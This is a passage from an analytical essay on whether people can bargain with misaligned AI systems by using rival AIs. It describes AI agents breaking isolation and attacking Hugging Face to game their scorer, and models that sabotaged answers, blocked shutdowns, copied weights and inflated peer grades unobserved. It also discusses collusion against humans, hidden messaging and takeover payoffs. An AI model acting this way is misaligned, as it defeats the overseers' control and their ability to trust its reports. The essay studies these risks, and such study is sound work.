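| Lab that the AI depends on | 500 / 200 | 0 / 1,500 | 2,000 / 0 | 4,000 / 4,000 |
| Lab that the AI can do without | 800 / 800 | 0 / 5,000 | 2,000 / 0 | 4,000 / 4,000 |
| Government that uses the AI for national security | 1,000 / 700 | 400 / 1,800 | 1,500 / 200 | 3,500 / 3,500 |

In the second and fourth rows, peace is stable if each side expects it, but mutual attack is also stable. In the other two rows, the AI does better by attacking no matter what the humans do, so both sides attack.

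Each version still has only two players, but rivals affect the payoffs in the lab games. A lab that shuts down its own AI may fall behind a competing lab. An AI that destroys the lab it still depends on may clear the way for a competitor's AI, which could then disable the first AI. Rivalry therefore makes attacking less attractive to both the lab and its AI, until the AI can manage without the lab.

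The government game also has an equilibrium in which each side attacks about 77 percent of the time. With these payoffs, attacking is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than about 77 percent likely to attack. This seems to show a bias away from conflict, although the draft describes it as a strong bias towards conflict.

A final version gives each side a third choice. The government can grant the AI more computing power in stages and a limited political voice, while keeping it dependent on human maintenance. The AI can make itself hard to remove by embedding itself in important systems and arranging backups elsewhere. If both do this, each gets 4,800. The draft calls this the only equilibrium, but mutual attack is also an equilibrium in its own table, because neither side gains by changing course alone. An AI that makes itself hard to remove also raises a customer's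 switching cost.

All these payoffs are invented. They show how dependence could change the result, but not how likely a real lab or government is to keep the peace.

### What the second AI could supply

The second AI could do the same work as the first. People can credibly refuse to deal with the first if they have already seen the second do the work and the second offers better terms. Redwood Research notes that the maximum people should pay one AI depends partly on whether they could make deals with others.

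But a second AI can't replace everything on Redwood Research's list. Two systems may know about the same security flaw, and once one reports it, the other can no longer bargain with that information. Only the first AI can stop its own sabotage, however. A developer that won't offer anything in return for this has to take the AI out of service, and it can credibly threaten to do so only if it can manage without that AI.

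The second AI could also provide information about the first. Suppose a confession from the first is worth 20 to the developer. The second charges 4 to investigate and has an even chance of finding equally good evidence. The investigation is worth 6 on average after the fee, so the developer should pay at most 14 for the confession. The developer's refusal to pay more is credible only if it can check the second AI's evidence, because an AI that gets paid for accusing a rival has a reason to invent some. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* similarly warns that an AI offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its own past scheming might scheme more and save the evidence to sell.

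People may be afraid to refuse the first AI because of what it could do next. If it demands something worth 20 and could do 30 in damage if refused, people lose less by agreeing. If a second AI could limit the damage to 5, they would do better to refuse. The second AI would have to act in time and be an independent rival that did not side with the first.

People can also use neither system. They might do the work themselves, rely on an older model that they trust, or wait. This can be a real outside option when both AI systems are untrustworthy, but a developer that would lose its lead by waiting may struggle to convince either system that it would wait.

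### When a better promise changes nothing

Suppose the first AI offers people 20 immediately, and the second promises 40 later. If the second has a 0.3 chance of keeping its promise, the promise is worth 12, so the first AI has no reason to improve its offer. It would have a reason only if that chance were above 0.5.

The break-even point moves if people have other things to lose.

| Situation | Chance of delivery at which the second AI's promise starts to bind |
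|---|---|
| A broken promise leaves people with nothing | 0.50 |
| Moving to the second AI also costs 4 | 0.60 |
| A broken promise also does 30 of damage | 0.71 |
| The first AI's offer is itself only 80 percent reliable | 0.40 |

The damage in the third row is the main difference from an ordinary purchase. A supplier that fails to deliver may waste a customer's money, but a misaligned AI could use the access people gave it to do harm.

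The damage from a failed deal can make using neither system the best choice. Suppose a failure would do 30 of damage. If the first AI offers 20 and is 80 percent reliable, its offer is worth 10 on average. If the second AI promises 40 but is only 30 percent reliable, its promise is worth minus 9. People who could get 15 on their own should refuse both. The first AI would then have to raise its offer to just over 26 or make it more reliable.

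### Who could enforce the promise?

If the second AI owned property that a court could seize, the court could order it to pay damages. This is one way property rights for AI systems could also help people. But Salib and Goldstein point out that courts can enforce only fairly small bargains. If an AI promised not to overthrow humanity and then did so, there would be no court left in which to sue it.

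People could also hold back their side of the deal until the AI delivers. If it has promised ten pieces of work worth 4 each, they could check each piece before supplying more computing power, so they never risk much at once. This works for a vaccine they can test, but not so well for a promise to stop sabotage, because a more capable AI may be able to hide what it is doing.

Redwood Research proposes holding the AI's payment in escrow and releasing it later, which also gives the AI a reason to want people to stay in control, since it might not get paid otherwise. But this does little to protect people from an AI that could take the money or gain more from a takeover. A third AI might enforce the promise, but people would then have to trust that AI.

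Salib and Goldstein accept that neither the losses from conflict nor the gains from trade would restrain an arbitrarily powerful AI. It would keep a promise only if it had some other reason to. Offers from rival AI systems are therefore more useful while people can still check the work and withhold something the AI needs. An AI that is close to self-sufficient would also have little reason to bid for human help.

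Humans may not be able to keep their promises either. A commenter on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* worries that a company can't guarantee how people will treat its models in the distant future, because it may no longer have the power to decide. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. These would suit an AI that expects to be replaced, though paying the AI quickly leaves humans less time to discover that it cheated.

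It may also be unclear who has made the deal. An AI usually forgets a conversation when it ends, so a promise made in one chat may not bind the same model in another. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the agreement, which might teach every copy what the model promised.

### Offers to real AI systems

Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic made Claude 3 Opus a real offer to test whether it would stop lying to experimenters if it could openly object to tasks. In some versions, objecting could also earn a donation of up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000.

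But offering Claude money made no more difference than offering it a chance to raise its objection with Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. If that result holds for other models, a rival might not win an AI's cooperation by offering more money. Claude had no competing offer in this experiment, and nobody bargained over the amount. The test shows that a model may respond to an offer, but gives little evidence of how it would respond to a threat to use another AI.

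An AI also has good reason to suspect a trick. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that developers have a strong incentive to fool their models into revealing misalignment. Researchers often put models in made-up situations without telling them, so a genuine offer may look like another test. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests treating a model's acceptance of a deal as evidence that it was scheming. That might help researchers study the problem, but it would give a cautious schemer another reason to refuse.

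Lukas Finnveden and two colleagues have proposed that developers mark real offers with a tag they never use deceptively, and compensate models they deceive in safety tests. The tag would be more credible if developers had a record of keeping their promises. The drawback is that developers could no longer use tagged offers to catch a model that was hiding its aims.

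## Whether rival AI systems would side with each other

A second AI can take over the first one's work or check its evidence only if the two act independently. Copies of one model may bargain as a single party, and models from different companies can be alike without anyone planning it. Even two AI systems with quite different aims could agree to work together against people. The second system would then not be an outside option, because anyone who turned to it would be negotiating with the first one's ally.

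### The argument for an alliance

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a world with many AI systems of similar ability that don't care about people and will soon be too clever for people to supervise. Some people hope to make such systems watch each other, since they would have no loyalty to each other either. The post predicts that they would cooperate even without that loyalty.

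Each AI would gain by leaving humanity out of a deal. If two AI systems and humanity divided 100 units equally, each would get about 33, but if the two AI systems split the units between themselves, each would get 50. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly claimed that it would be a "natural and obvious equilibrium" for 20 superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any person) to cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

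If 20 AI systems and people as a group split everything equally, leaving people out would raise each AI's share only from 4.8 percent to 5 percent. But people start out owning nearly everything. If they kept 80 percent and each AI had 1 percent, leaving them out would multiply each AI's share by five.

Even if rival AIs have a motive to side with each other, they also need assurance that the others won't cheat. Yudkowsky thinks that sufficiently intelligent systems could get this by reasoning about each other's code, and that a group of them "can probably behave as a single agent". In his example, one AI designs tiny machines and another checks the designs. The designer secretly wants to make staples, and the checker secretly wants to make paperclips. The designer could commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. A checker that could verify this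 commitment would have a good reason to approve the designs. People could not join such a deal, because they cannot reliably tell what an AI's code commits it to.

The LessWrong post adds that the AI systems might hide messages in ordinary text, or jointly build a successor that pursues a weighted mix of their aims. It describes these methods as plausible but unnecessary, and bases its argument on how often the parties talk.

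It compares humanity to a tribe visited by two industrial nations that hate each other. A member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other. Before he next meets with that nation, the two nations talk to each other many times, the scheme comes out, and the nation that would have been trapped makes the other a better offer. The tribe loses even though neither nation likes or fully trusts the other.

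### When an AI would prefer a human ally

The argument that rival AI systems would side with each other holds only if they are indifferent to people, they have a good chance of winning, and each finds the other's promises at least roughly as reliable as human ones.

Suppose the 100 units are everything there is to divide, and system B proposes to system A that they take it all and keep 50 each. A can join, or it can warn people in return for a promised share, and people then shut B down. If A joins and the plan fails, A gets nothing.

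Write *q* for the plan's chance of success, *r* for the chance that B then honours the split, and *h* for the chance that people keep their promise. Joining is worth 50*qr* to A, and a promised share of *x* is worth *hx*. A therefore prefers the human ally if

*x* > 50*qr*/*h*.

| Plan succeeds (*q*) | B honours the split (*r*) | People keep their promise (*h*) | People must promise A more than |
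|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 135 (impossible) |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 6 |

People cannot promise A enough to win it over if the plan is likely to work and A barely trusts them. Better security can make up for some of that distrust. If it cuts the plan's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.2, a promise of just over 30 is enough, even though people are no more trustworthy than before.

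These figures assume that B never offers more than half. But B will be shut down if A talks, so it has reason to offer A almost everything, which would double every figure in the last column. People could still win A over in the first case, but they would have to give it 90. The story of the tribe is about this kind of counteroffer. If people can make their offer and then stop A and B from communicating, the lower figures apply.

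B might also warn people first. If A thinks there is a 40 percent chance of that, the 45 in the first row falls to 27. People might therefore gain by announcing a reward for whichever AI comes forward first, as police do with suspects, provided both systems believe the offer.

### Different aims and opposite aims

AI systems could form an alliance even if they are misaligned with each other. A commenter on *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* objects that misaligned systems would mostly seek power for their own goals, which would make them misaligned with each other too, and this may well be true.

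Suppose two AIs, A and B, each want all 100 units and agree to remove people and then toss a coin for everything. The coin toss is worth 50 to A, and being shut down is worth nothing. A would be indifferent between the coin toss and being shut down only if B's victory were as bad for A as A's own would be good. That could be true if B wanted to destroy whatever A wanted to build, but not if A simply wanted paperclips and B wanted staples.

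Rivalry between misaligned AI allies matters more after they have won. The commenter expects them to turn on each other then, as Germany and Japan might have done if they had won the Second World War. If system A expects to be weaker than system B at that point, B's promise of half the gains is worth very little to A. People might be the safer ally for A because they are less able to overpower it later, as long as people still have something to offer.

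The commenter also thinks that some AI systems will be partly aligned and could form a coalition around human interests. Even limited concern for people would greatly reduce the share they had to offer an AI system for its help. Suppose A values each unit that people get at 0.3 of a unit of its own, every promise is reliable, and the plan is certain to work. Joining B is worth 50 units to A. If A sides with people and takes 29, people keep 71, which is worth about 21 to A, so its total is just over 50. Without that concern, A would need more than 50 for itself to side with people. If it valued people's units at half its own, even a very small share would be enough.

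Partly aligned systems would not necessarily care about people in the same way. For example, two systems might both want to keep people alive, but one might want to take away their pleasure and the other to increase it. They could compromise by keeping people alive and leaving their pleasure unchanged.

As for the tribe, the commenter pointed out that real colonial powers mostly fought each other, and that tribes fared very differently, apparently depending partly on which power they sided with. The post's author asked how often playing both sides had left colonised people better off. The commenter conceded that it generally had not, but said that the Cherokee did much better than the Pequot. On this view, rival powers could reduce people's losses without leaving them better off than if neither power had come.

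### How easily a conspiracy would break

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that researchers had been too quick to assume that very capable AI systems would collude. He said collusion is easier when the systems are few and similar, when they can talk freely and watch each other's behaviour over many rounds, and when the plan can survive a few defectors. Designers can reverse each of these conditions by using many different systems, limiting communication between them, assigning some to find fault with others, and presenting each problem with no memory of the last.

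A plot is harder to keep secret when more AI systems know about it, if each decides independently whether to report it. Suppose each system is 90 percent likely to keep quiet, and a single warning is enough to stop the plot. The plot stays secret 81 percent of the time with two systems, but only 12 percent of the time with 20.

Having more partners also lowers the reward needed to get an AI to inform. If the plan can fail only because someone informs, keeping quiet with one partner is worth 45 to an AI, since it has a 90 percent chance of getting a share of 50. With 19 partners, keeping quiet is worth only about 0.7, because the AI's share falls to 5 and someone else will probably inform. A believable reward of 1 unit would then be enough.

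Both results depend on the systems deciding independently. If they reason so similarly that they all make the same choice, the plot stays secret 90 percent of the time, however many systems there are. Yudkowsky and Drexler seem to disagree mainly about whether the systems would decide independently. Yudkowsky expects capable systems to predict each other and cooperate on that basis, while Drexler thinks designers can make them too different, and too ignorant of each other's situation, to do so.

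The calculation also changes if a warning would not end the plot. A plot that could survive five defectors out of 20 systems would have enough support 99 percent of the time. Adding more systems could then make things worse, since the plotters would have more potential recruits.

In an exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky accepted that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate with each other, but doubted that they could protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler replied that systems with limited tasks could still be excellent at engineering, planning and testing defences. So the two disagree less about today's AI systems than about much more capable ones.

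Drexler claims only that people could build a group of systems that would not collude. Two commercial AI systems that a customer plays off against each other meet few of his conditions for preventing collusion. There are only two of them, they may be able to communicate over the internet, and their developers trained them on much of the same text. One commenter who found Drexler's argument convincing still thought that, with just two unconstrained systems, collusion would become almost certain as they approached superintelligence.

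### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack.

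Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they shared an interest in fooling the program that scored them. They hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

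The agents organised themselves with little difficulty, though METR also found that coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. (The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and warn that these were often unreliable.)

This is good evidence that agents from one developer can cooperate on a large scale without instructions to do so, but much weaker evidence about rivals. The agents ran on several models, but all of them came from OpenAI, and many had the same goal. One agent's success apparently didn't hurt the others, so they had nothing to divide and little reason to undercut each other. A Claude agent and an OpenAI agent competing for the same contract would be in a very different position.

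The failure of the isolation is more relevant to rivals. Drexler's proposal relies partly on limiting communication, and here the agents found a channel their developer had not intended. Anyone who keeps two rival systems apart so that neither can answer the other's offer would have to guard against such channels.

### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested how eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers treat other AI systems. Each model had an ordinary task and learned about another AI and their past interactions. Doing the task properly could lead to the other AI being shut down. Dawn Song, who led the research at Berkeley, told Fortune (2026) that the prompt never mentioned protecting the other AI, and that the model learned about that AI from documents in its environment.

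All eight models sometimes protected the peer. They put errors into their answers, changed settings to prevent a shutdown, or tried to copy the peer's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. When asked to grade a peer, some models inflated its scores only when they thought nobody was watching. Rates of protection reached 99 percent in the most extreme case. The models protected peers that had been cooperative more often, but they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative.

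A developer that pays one AI to investigate another should therefore not assume the report will be honest, even if the two systems have never communicated or made a deal. This weakens one of the main uses of a second system.

However, the behaviour may have little to do with siding against people. The researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or something like solidarity with other AI systems. A replication with five of the models supports the first explanation, as it found no significant difference between how they protected an AI facing shutdown and a human employee facing dismissal. A model that is averse to harming anyone might not reliably report other AIs, but it would also be reluctant to join them in attacking people. In one family of models, protection tended to decline as the models got larger, though not steadily.

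These tests also don't show what a model would do if it stood to gain from a peer's removal. In a better test for bargaining, researchers would tell a model that it was competing with another for a job, give it evidence that the other had sabotaged some work, and offer it the job for an accurate report. They could vary the size of the reward and whether the peer came from the same developer or a rival. They could also let the two models talk first. If the models agreed to keep quiet and both did so, that would be much closer to the alliance that Yudkowsky expects.

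### When rivals fight

Rival AI systems might also cooperate so poorly with each other that people suffer. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that neither intelligence nor good intentions would reliably prevent this. The American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, though both would have considered it a catastrophe.

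One cause is that two systems may have different standards of fairness. Suppose A thinks that whoever contributed more should get more, and demands 60 of 100 units. B believes in equal shares and will not take less than 50. Each has committed to refusing less, so that others cannot exploit it. If they fight and destroy 40 units, only 60 remain, or 30 each if they end up with equal shares. Both would have done better under either standard, since the smallest share would have been the 40 units B got under A's.

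The other cause is that they may hold different beliefs about each other. A might make a threat that it intends to carry out, while B has learned from experience with other systems that such threats are usually bluffs. More intelligence does not necessarily help, because they could also disagree about which standard is fair or which starting belief is reasonable. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers the objection that they could fight a limited war and then resume bargaining, but replies that very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments might make that impossible.

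Systems that different developers train separately are more likely to clash in this way, since each learns to bargain with the partners it meets in training. Human groups also differ in how they bargain. In single-offer bargaining games, Western students' average offers are usually 42 to 48 percent of the total, but averages ranged from 25 to 57 percent in a study of fifteen small-scale societies. People also tend to cooperate less when they play someone from another culture, although distrust of strangers could also explain this.

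The risk of a fight can make a rival's better offer not worth accepting. Suppose people get 50 from system A, and its rival B offers them 60. If there is a one in five chance that A would respond by attacking B, and the fight would leave people with nothing, moving to B is worth only 48 on average. People would stay with A, which would have no reason to improve its terms. A might also encourage them to overestimate the danger.

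The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that developers could prevent conflicts between their AI systems by making them compatible or by building a single system together. It thinks a joint system would probably be better for the world, though developers may prefer to keep their own. But a joint system would leave people with no rival system to bargain with. Compatible systems would leave people an alternative, but training them together until they reliably reach agreement might also make them better at striking deals that leave people out.
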